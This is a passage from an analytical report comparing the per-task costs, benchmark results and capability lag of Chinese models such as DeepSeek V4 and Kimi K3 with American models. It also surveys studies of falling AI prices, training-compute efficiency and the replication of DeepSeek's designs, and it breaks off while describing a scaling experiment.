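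The formula assumes that the customer can recognise a failure for free and that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. In practice, someone often has to check the work. If each check takes 50 cents' worth of a person's time, the totals rise to $1.40 and $0.69, and the success rate matters far more than the price of tokens. There are also some tasks that a model can't complete however many times it tries.

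### CAISI's comparisons at similar performance

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a cost comparison after testing three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. On 13 of them, one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model tested, for similar performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini.

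CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, cited the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Tom's Hardware pointed out that CAISI had not tested V3.2, which DeepSeek released that week. The political interest is a reason to scrutinise CAISI's methods, but its next cost comparison mostly favoured DeepSeek.

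As part of an evaluation of V4-Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) compared the model's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was about as capable and not much more expensive per token. It ran V4-Pro on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning, then calculated costs from the developers' list prices.

| Price per million tokens | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
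|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Its output tokens cost 23% less, so the 53% saving must also come from cheap cached input or shorter answers. Where V4-Pro cost more, it must have used more tokens or read a lot of fresh input.

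CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, so its figures leave out the cost of failures. This probably makes little difference, because the two models had similar success rates. The largest gap was on OTIS-AIME 2025, a mathematics test, where V4-Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.4 mini 90%. Dividing each model's cost by its success rate on that test would lower V4-Pro's cost relative to GPT-5.4 mini's by about 7%. Failed attempts could change the result more if one model used far more tokens on them than the other.

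The choice of GPT-5.4 mini is easier to question, because CAISI excluded American models with much more expensive tokens. Such a model can still be cheap per task if it uses few tokens. CAISI therefore compared V4-Pro with one cheap rival, which may not be the cheapest per task.

It also went out of date quickly. If DeepSeek's temporary 75% discount applied to all three kinds of token, the same runs would have cost 65% to 88% less than on GPT-5.4 mini during the discount period.

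### The cost of running a whole set of tests

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company in San Francisco, combines the results of about ten tests into an Intelligence Index and publishes what each model costs to run through them. The figures for April 2026 come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026):

| Model | Index score | Cost of the full run |
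|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | $71 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 47 | $113 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 52 | $1,071 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | $948 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | $4,811 |

Output tokens cost $3.48 per million on V4-Pro and $4 on Moonshot's K2.6, but the full run cost 13% more on V4-Pro, which also scored lower. V4-Pro generated 190 million output tokens, among the most of any model tested. At list price, these account for about $660 of its $1,071 total. K2.6's input tokens may also have been cheaper, so output length may not explain the whole difference.

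The comparison with Opus 4.7 shows a smaller version of the same effect. Opus's output price was about seven times as high, but its run cost only 4.5 times as much.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index to give more weight to tasks in which models work as agents, and began publishing an average cost per task. V4-Pro cost 4 cents, GPT-5.5 99 cents and Claude Opus 4.8 $1.78. These averages cover every task attempted, including those the model failed. V4-Pro scored 44 on the revised index and GPT-5.5 scored 55. If each model's cost is divided by its score, GPT-5.5 costs about 20 times as much as V4-Pro, down from about 25 times. This is only a rough correction for failures, because the index isn't a simple success rate.

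In two months, V4-Pro's cost advantage over the current Opus model grew from 4.5-fold to about 45-fold. DeepSeek's discount accounts for a factor of four in that growth. Much of the rest probably comes from cached input, which agents use heavily. In April, Artificial Analysis listed V4-Pro's cached input at $0.145 per million tokens, ten times the price CAISI used a week later. In June, Artificial Analysis began to report how caching affected each model's cost. A buyer whose work involves little repeated input would have seen a much smaller gap.

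A model with a lower token price can cost almost as much per task. Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost per task of $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol, a saving of only 10%. K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6, but each token cost 3.75 times as much, so its output cost was about three times as high.

K3's price advantage was larger in later figures. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* reports Artificial Analysis's estimates as 86 cents for K3, $1.86 for Sol and 3 cents for V4-Flash. OpenAI had not raised its prices, so the higher figure for Sol probably reflects a setting with more reasoning. K3 was 10% cheaper than Sol in the earlier figures and 54% cheaper in the later ones.

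The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* describes the 3 cents as the cost of the full benchmark suite, but it is the average for a single task. A later comparison, Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Claude Opus 5*, puts the July version of V4-Flash at 11 cents per task, likely because DeepSeek raised its prices in August. The same page gives 43 cents for Claude Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting, so a customer can also cut costs considerably by lowering the reasoning setting of an expensive model.

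Speed also matters when someone is waiting for the result. On AA-Briefcase, a newer test based on business projects lasting several weeks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 took about 2.5 times as long per task as Claude Fable 5. But cheap models aren't always slow. In *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*, Artificial Analysis reports that V4.1 Flash averaged about seven minutes per task on the main index and xAI's Grok 4.5 more than eight.

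Artificial Analysis has no obvious stake in whether Chinese or American models do better, but its choice of methods still affects the results. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* calculates costs from each model's typical rate of cached input, which may differ from a particular customer's. It also uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to grade AA-Briefcase. Using three judges reduces the risk that a model favours its own family, but all three companies are American.

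### Public tests and tests kept secret

A model trained for a public benchmark, even by accident, will look more capable, and cheaper per solved task, than it would on a customer's own work. CAISI's V4-Pro evaluation included two tests that developers could not easily have prepared for. One was PortBench, an unpublished test that requires a model to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. The other was a version of the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 whose problems only a few outside parties may have seen.

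| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity, public) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, mostly held out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |

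V4-Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software test and 16 behind on the held-out one, PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini shows almost exactly the same pattern, and V4-Pro also did badly on the cybersecurity test, which is public. DeepSeek may have trained for the public software test, but a simpler explanation for the wider gap is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones better. The comparison with GPT-5.4 mini doesn't rule out such training, because OpenAI could have trained its small model for public tests too. It does suggest that V4-Pro's weakness on new tasks is typical of models at its level, including American ones.

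Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, gave similar results. Zhipu placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, but on PortBench the model scored only 42%, significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

The largest gaps have been on long tasks that require tools. In late 2025, CAISI found Moonshot's K2 Thinking within about half a point of GPT-5 on the knowledge exam MMLU-Pro and slightly ahead on one mathematics test. But K2 Thinking scored 40% on the cybersecurity test Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

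Kimi K3 was also uneven. The British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. It gives no costs, but by the formula above, K3 would need about ten attempts per success and the best models fewer than two. K3 would therefore be cheaper only if each attempt cost less than about a sixth as much. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the weakness.

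Newer tests of professional work show smaller gaps for Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it between sixth and eighth in six fields. It trailed the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, by 3 points in strategy and operations and by 15 in engineering. V4.1 Flash trailed Opus 5.5 by 12 to 28 points. A cheap Chinese model again performed much like a cheap American one, with V4.1 Flash scoring close to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in every field.

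Customers who use a model for factual work have to pay for more checking if it states wrong answers confidently instead of declining to answer. In Artificial Analysis's April tests, when V4-Pro did not answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 94% of the time rather than declining. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 84% for the July version of V4-Flash, about the same as for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

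### How far behind are the cheap models?

The length of the lag determines which American model is a fair match for V4-Pro, and so affects the cost comparison. If V4-Pro is as good as Claude Opus 4.6, the fair comparison is with expensive models and the saving is large. If it is only as good as GPT-5.4 mini, the saving at April's list prices was modest, and V4-Pro sometimes cost more.

CAISI estimates the lag by treating benchmark problems like exam questions. It gives each model a capability, θ, and each problem a difficulty, δ, and finds the values that best fit all the results:

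probability of solving a problem = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts capability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. V4-Pro's odds of solving a typical problem were therefore about a third of Opus 4.6's and a fourteenth of GPT-5.5's.

| Model | Source of the estimate | Lag |
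|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek's own benchmark results, as CAISI read them | about 2 months |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek's judgement | 3 to 6 months |
| V4-Pro | CAISI | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity only | about 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | Raschka | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days |

DeepSeek's own estimate of its lag was more modest than its benchmark results suggested, and the upper end of that estimate is only two months shorter than CAISI's. CAISI had an interest in finding a long lag, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running the model correctly. But outsiders can't check PortBench, and a different mix of subjects would give a different lag, as the two estimates for GLM-5.2 show.

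CAISI also gave every model the same token budget on the agentic tests, which makes sense for measuring capability but less sense for measuring value. At April's prices, a million output tokens from GPT-5.5 cost as much as 8.6 million from V4-Pro. A customer could have spent some of the savings on more attempts, though this helps only on tasks that V4-Pro can sometimes solve.

### A claim from company data

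Benchmarks may not resemble ordinary office work, so evidence from companies would be useful. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, told Fortune that Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. Osmonbekov, who reported the claim, doesn't give a sample size or define "task" or "reasonably well". Larridin's customers may also give the Chinese models easier work. The figure is an informed impression from a company that sells this kind of measurement, and nobody outside Larridin can check it.

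Even if the claim is right, a company would save less than four fifths of its bill. Suppose it tries the Chinese model on everything and passes the failed quarter to an American model. If all tasks cost the same, it pays 20% of the original bill for the first attempts and 25% for the second, a saving of 55%. The failed tasks are likely to be the harder ones, and if they cost three times as much as the others, the saving falls to 30%. If the company could identify the hard tasks in advance and send them straight to the American model, it would save 40%. It would still have to pay engineers to find the failures, which could easily cost more than it saved on tokens.

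## Statistical studies of efficiency and price

CAISI's comparison of V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini went out of date within weeks because DeepSeek changed its prices. Other researchers have used data on dozens of models to estimate how fast prices and training costs usually fall. Their estimates provide a baseline for the Chinese releases, since a low cost is remarkable only if it is below that trend.

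### The price of a fixed test score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They took each model's score and token use from Epoch AI, and the lowest price any provider charged from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. Multiplying tokens by price gave the cost of running each benchmark. They then fitted this equation to the results:

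log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) − c × years

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Because the equation includes the score, c measures how fast the cost falls for models that score equally well. If c is 1.67, the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year. The main analysis covers only the best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

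| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | – | – |

The last two columns separate better methods from other reasons for lower prices. Competition can force a company to cut its profit margin, but prices for open-weight models should already be close to cost. Hardware with the same performance also gets about 30% cheaper each year. Dividing by that improvement (a factor of 1.43) leaves a gain of roughly three times a year, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better data, distillation and mixtures of experts.

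The threefold figure applies only to the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. The estimate of software progress is too uncertain to rule out zero. Prices can also change for reasons unrelated to efficiency. DeepSeek's 75% discount on V4-Pro, which came after the study period, would have looked like a fourfold efficiency gain.

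Earlier researchers had found that prices fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, but they measured the price per token. Newer models often generate many more tokens to reach an answer, so the price of a token falls faster than the price of a result. Gundlach and colleagues corrected for this and still found that the rate of decline varied widely by level of ability. The cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7.

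Du found much slower declines in list prices. The price of an input token halved every 1.10 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, which means it fell by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. But Du grouped models by price, so a model that becomes much cheaper moves into another group instead of lowering the average in its own. Du's longest comparison avoids this problem. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, in February 2025. The price fell 600-fold, or by a factor of about 3.9 a year.

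### Training compute for a fixed capability

Training costs are harder to study because few developers publish their compute, and because a benchmark becomes useless for comparison once most models get nearly everything right. To compare old models with new ones, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale using their results on 38 benchmarks. The method resembles the one CAISI used to estimate how far Chinese models lag, but works with whole benchmarks instead of individual problems. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

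capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share the same methods and data and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With k fixed, they calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

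e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

For comparison, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods and data account for roughly half their progress and larger training runs for the rest.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on twelve models from one company. The first two Llama generations give estimates of five and four times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives about 20 because extra compute helped its models less. Matching a year of better methods with compute alone would therefore take a much larger increase. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from 1 to 50 times a year. They also assumed that better methods save the same share of compute at every scale, but lacked the data to test this.

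The Epoch AI essay on progress in AI software collects this and other estimates. An older study found a threefold gain a year in pretraining, with an interval from 1.5 to 64. That study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate could therefore be up to nine times lower. The essay's own guess, which includes post-training, is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

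### Catch-up efficiency

None of these studies directly measures how much compute a follower saves. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, to measure the effect of each model's own training. Catch-up efficiency also includes whatever a follower gains from distillation and published research.

A December 2025 analysis, which the Epoch AI essay also covers, estimated this rate from models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, the analyst listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. A line fitted to these records shows how fast the requirement fell. The median across the scores was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60. The analyst's overall guess was 20 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

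One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove the result. Many people believe Meta and xAI used enormous amounts of compute to make up for less efficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a score, almost any later model that reaches it will look like a breakthrough. When the analyst excluded both, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the two models inflate the average but are not the main cause of the fast rate.

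The method has more serious problems. Each line passes through only a few models, and one has a slope of 30,000 times a year. In another case, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which would be a 244-million-fold saving if that rate continued for a year. The analysis also counts only training compute. Reasoning models do some of their work when they answer a question, so part of the compute saved in training is used in serving instead. Later developers may also have aimed their training more closely at the tests in the index.

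| Estimate | What stays fixed | What falls | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du | Price group | Price of an input token | 1.6 to 1.9 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score | Cost of running the benchmark | 5 to 10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | Benchmark score | The same cost, for open-weight models and after hardware gains | about 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Estimated capability | Training compute, without distilled models | about 6 times |
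| Catch-up analysis | Index score | Least training compute anyone has needed | 16 to 60 times |

These rates should not be multiplied together, because some improvements, such as mixture of experts, reduce both training and serving costs and so appear in several rows.

### Did DeepSeek-V3 break the trend?

Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 6.4 times as much as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, which came out 21 months later. If methods improve by a constant factor each year, the expected saving over 21 months is that factor to the power of 1.75:

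| Yearly gain | Expected saving over 21 months |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 times |
| 6 times | 23 times |
| 10 times | 56 times |
| 16 times | 128 times |

A saving of 6.4 times would put V3 slightly behind even the slowest of these trends. But V3 was a better model than GPT-4, and the simple ratio does not account for that.

The capability index that Epoch AI publishes gives a rough way to add that credit. It scores GPT-4 at 125.8 and V3 at 136.5. The index is a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' measure, and one of their units is worth about 24 points. The V3 score is for an updated version from March 2025, so the comparison covers 24 months:

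capability gap = 10.7 points ÷ 24 ≈ 0.45 units

compute needed to close the gap with GPT-4's methods = e^(0.45 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 14.5 times as much

total saving = 6.4 × 14.5 ≈ 93 times in two years, or just under 10 times a year

V3's higher capability matters more than its lower compute. The result is above Ho and colleagues' central estimate of six times a year but close to the Epoch AI essay's guess of ten. Using each Llama generation's value of k instead of the average gives a range of 8 to 16 times a year.

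The original V3 from December 2024 probably scored somewhat lower than the update. It would have needed about 131 points to match the sixfold trend. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129.8, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.1. V3 was close to the American models of that period but weaker than Sonnet, so it was probably on the sixfold trend or modestly ahead of it.

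This test is loose because the error ranges of the GPT-4 and V3 scores overlap slightly and OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's compute. If the true figure were half the estimate, the saving for the updated V3 would fall from about tenfold a year to sevenfold. That possibility is worth taking seriously because Anthropic has disclosed that outsiders overestimated its compute.

The choice of comparison model matters even more. The updated V3 took about an eleventh of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and scored 8.8 points higher. The same calculation gives a 100-fold saving in eight months, equivalent to a thousandfold saving in a year, which is far faster than methods were improving across the field. Llama was a dense model that needed an unusually large amount of compute for its performance, so comparing V3 with Llama makes V3 look more exceptional than comparing it with GPT-4 does.

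Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was an expected point on a long-running curve of falling costs. Comparing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and assuming that costs fall fourfold a year, he concluded that V3 was on trend at best and probably not even that. The comparison with GPT-4 is more favourable, placing V3 on or modestly ahead of a steeper, sixfold trend. The Epoch AI essay makes a similar argument about R1. If the compute requirement falls severalfold each year, it is less surprising that DeepSeek came close to o1 within months, especially if distillation helped.

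DeepSeek can be on trend and still have contributed something new. The trend exists because developers keep finding improvements such as small experts and latent attention, and a company that stopped looking for them would fall behind it.

### Signs of faster progress in 2026

These studies use data that end in 2025 or earlier, except for Du's price data, which run to March 2026, and the pace may have changed since then. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the pretraining loss (the prediction error before any post-training) of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured this loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training.

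METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is about 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心. Loss fell from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. That improvement took 21 months and would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

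Anthropic's progress accelerated less. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. If an unreleased model is counted, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 between April and November 2026, or about 0.043 a year, which is 2.4 times as fast. The two companies measure loss on different text, so only the changes in pace can be compared.

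The cause of OpenAI's acceleration is disputed. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was mostly catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem with a model known as Spud in about March 2026, when it applied two years of accumulated research at once and made good use of hardware that was already available. The timing fits, since Spud arrived almost exactly when the loss began to fall faster. If this is right, extrapolating the 2026 rate would overestimate progress, because OpenAI can use up the backlog only once. The loss record alone is not enough to settle the question, because separating better methods from larger runs would also require the training compute behind each model.

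Measures of capability have not shown a comparable jump in 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the two leading companies each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore reflect the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gained a year or so earlier, rather than AI tools starting to speed up research.

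Loss and capability can diverge because loss is measured before reinforcement learning. The figures below show how large the difference can be. 机器之心 reports them from Anthropic's and OpenAI's charts, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
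| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher on capability. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at prediction but only third in capability. An efficiency study that measured prediction loss instead of test scores would therefore miss nearly all of the progress from GPT-4o to o3.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes another reason that METR has suggested. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a large improvement in prediction might not bring an equally large improvement on tasks that allow long reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

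### Why total spending rises while prices fall

The cost of a fixed capability can fall quickly while the best models become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, though this estimate is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record holders. In their example, computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement requires 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

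Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from spending more per question. In the same study, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast at a constant cost of running the test. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software.

Chinese prices have also moved in both directions. Between the launches of R1 and the more capable V4-Flash, DeepSeek's output price fell by a factor of about five per year. Three months later, Moonshot launched the much more expensive Kimi K3. Compared with before, customers satisfied with R1's performance could pay much less, but those who wanted the best Chinese model had to pay nearly seven times as much.

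Total spending also depends on how much customers buy:

total spending = price of a task × number of tasks

If the price of a task falls fivefold but customers buy ten times as many tasks, total spending doubles. Spending on AI hardware has grown since R1's release, as Nvidia's revenue shows. This doesn't prove that lower prices caused the growth, because customers were also buying abilities that earlier models lacked.

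Developers add to the total by spending their savings on further research. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development, ran at about 2.6 times the previous year's rate. Kaplan argues that a company might stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, but considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to 机器之心, this is because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of compute.

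DeepSeek made the same choice on a smaller scale. It used its better methods to build V4-Flash, which took less pretraining compute than V3, but also to build V4-Pro, which took three times as much as V3.

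## Replications and scaling experiments: do the savings carry over?

A downward trend across the field doesn't show whether one developer can repeat another's savings. Since V3's release, other companies have built models on DeepSeek's published designs, and researchers have tested how the benefit of a new method changes as training runs grow.

### Who adopted the designs

Within seven months of V3, a second company, Moonshot, had managed a similar training run with K2, whose design closely followed V3's. Moonshot added experts and halved the number of attention heads to 64 to reduce the compute needed for long texts, according to *Read on Kimi-K2*. *Kimi K2* reports no loss spikes in pretraining. The run took about a tenth less compute than V3's, if compute is estimated as six times the active parameters times the training tokens.

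The French company Mistral chose a very similar layout for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, with 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters active. *Motif 3* (2026), from the South Korean company Motif Technologies, combines ideas from several Chinese developers. Its latent attention, biases for balancing the experts and constrained mixing between layers resemble DeepSeek's, and it adds a gating mechanism from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

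| Model | Routed experts used per token | Share | How it limits the KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 256 | 3.1% | Latent attention |
| Kimi K2 | 8 of 384 | 2.1% | Latent attention |
| Motif 3 | 8 of 384 | 2.1% | A variant of latent attention |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 22 of 512 | 4.3% | Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size memory, plus some attention layers |
| Kimi K3 | 16 of 896 | 1.8% | Linear attention in about three quarters of layers |

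Nvidia's model in this table (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026) uses 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token. Its attention layers have only two shared sets of keys and values, so each one caches 512 numbers per token, slightly fewer than the 576 in V3. Developers can therefore get this saving without copying DeepSeek's latent attention.

Ideas also seem to have moved from American to Chinese labs. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super uses a design called LatentMoE, which shortens the list of numbers representing each token from 4,096 to 1,024 before the routed experts process it. Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which halves the list using what its announcement calls Stable LatentMoE.

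*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports one of the stronger results from another developer (despite its name, the model isn't from Moonshot). The model uses 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters per token, fewer than all but one of the models its developers compared it with. In their tests, it ranked first or second among open-weight models on most agentic and coding benchmarks but did worse on hard science questions.

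Adoption is weaker evidence than an ablation. A company may copy a design because it is proven and existing software supports it, without measuring what it saves. The strong scores also depend on data and post-training, which differ between these models.

### What a paper leaves out

R1's training method was harder to repeat than V3's architecture. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported in *DAPO* that their first attempt at reinforcement learning with GRPO brought Qwen2.5-32B to only 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted important details. After several changes, they reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. One change was to discard questions that the model answered correctly every time or wrongly every time, because it learns nothing from them.

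A capable team therefore needed about two months to work out the missing know-how, and it published its code and data so that others wouldn't have to repeat the work. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project took an easier route and roughly matched DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model by training on R1's answers. That reproduces the distillation but not the reinforcement learning behind R1.

For K3, Moonshot published some of its software as well as the design. Kimi's announcement lists MoonEP for communication between chips, AgentEnv for running the environments in which agents train, and FlashKDA, a fast program for K3's linear attention. On Nvidia's H20, FlashKDA processes prompts 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as an existing open-source program for the same calculation. A developer who had only the equations and used the older program would have run that step at about half the speed.

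Moonshot disclosed much less about the training run. Tencent Tech argues that the difficulty now lies in keeping thousands of chips busy and making the model learn well, rather than in running a model of K3's size. K3's parameters would fit on just over 70 chips with 80 GB each, and Nvidia ran training steps for a dense model with a trillion parameters on 3,072 chips back in 2021. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, within days of K3's launch, so it can't have learned how to build the model from K3's technical report. At least two Chinese companies therefore already had the necessary skills.

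Data may be the most valuable thing missing from these papers. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data explains most of the efficiency gains in language models, though he sees latent attention and Muon as signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training old and new model designs on old and new collections of text. At 10^19 FLOP, the best public data of 2025 reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0 compared with 2019 data. The newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If V3's savings split similarly, a developer using DeepSeek's design with ordinary data would miss most of them.

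There are two reasons not to apply that split directly to V3. Anyone can download the datasets used in the experiment, so improvements in data carry over when developers publish them. Dwarkesh Patel and Han also expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. They think newer designs are valuable mainly because they make very large runs possible, by preventing instability or memory problems that would never arise in a small experiment.

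### Gains that grow with the training run

Epoch AI points out that the designs of GPT-2 and V3 don't look different enough to explain the gains that fast estimates of progress imply. If methods improved tenfold a year, V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Gundlach also led the study of benchmark prices, but this paper is about training compute. It defines the gain from a new method as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs C operations to reach a certain loss, the new one needs C ÷ f(C). Most earlier studies assumed that f was the same at every scale.

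The first experiments were ablations that changed one component at a time in a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from normalising each token's numbers before a layer's calculations instead of after. Using AdamW instead of an older optimiser gave a 1.67-fold gain, newer position encodings 1.44-fold and a newer activation function 1.17-fold. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

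They then trained models of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. For a modern transformer and for the LSTM, the older design it replaced, the curves were:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

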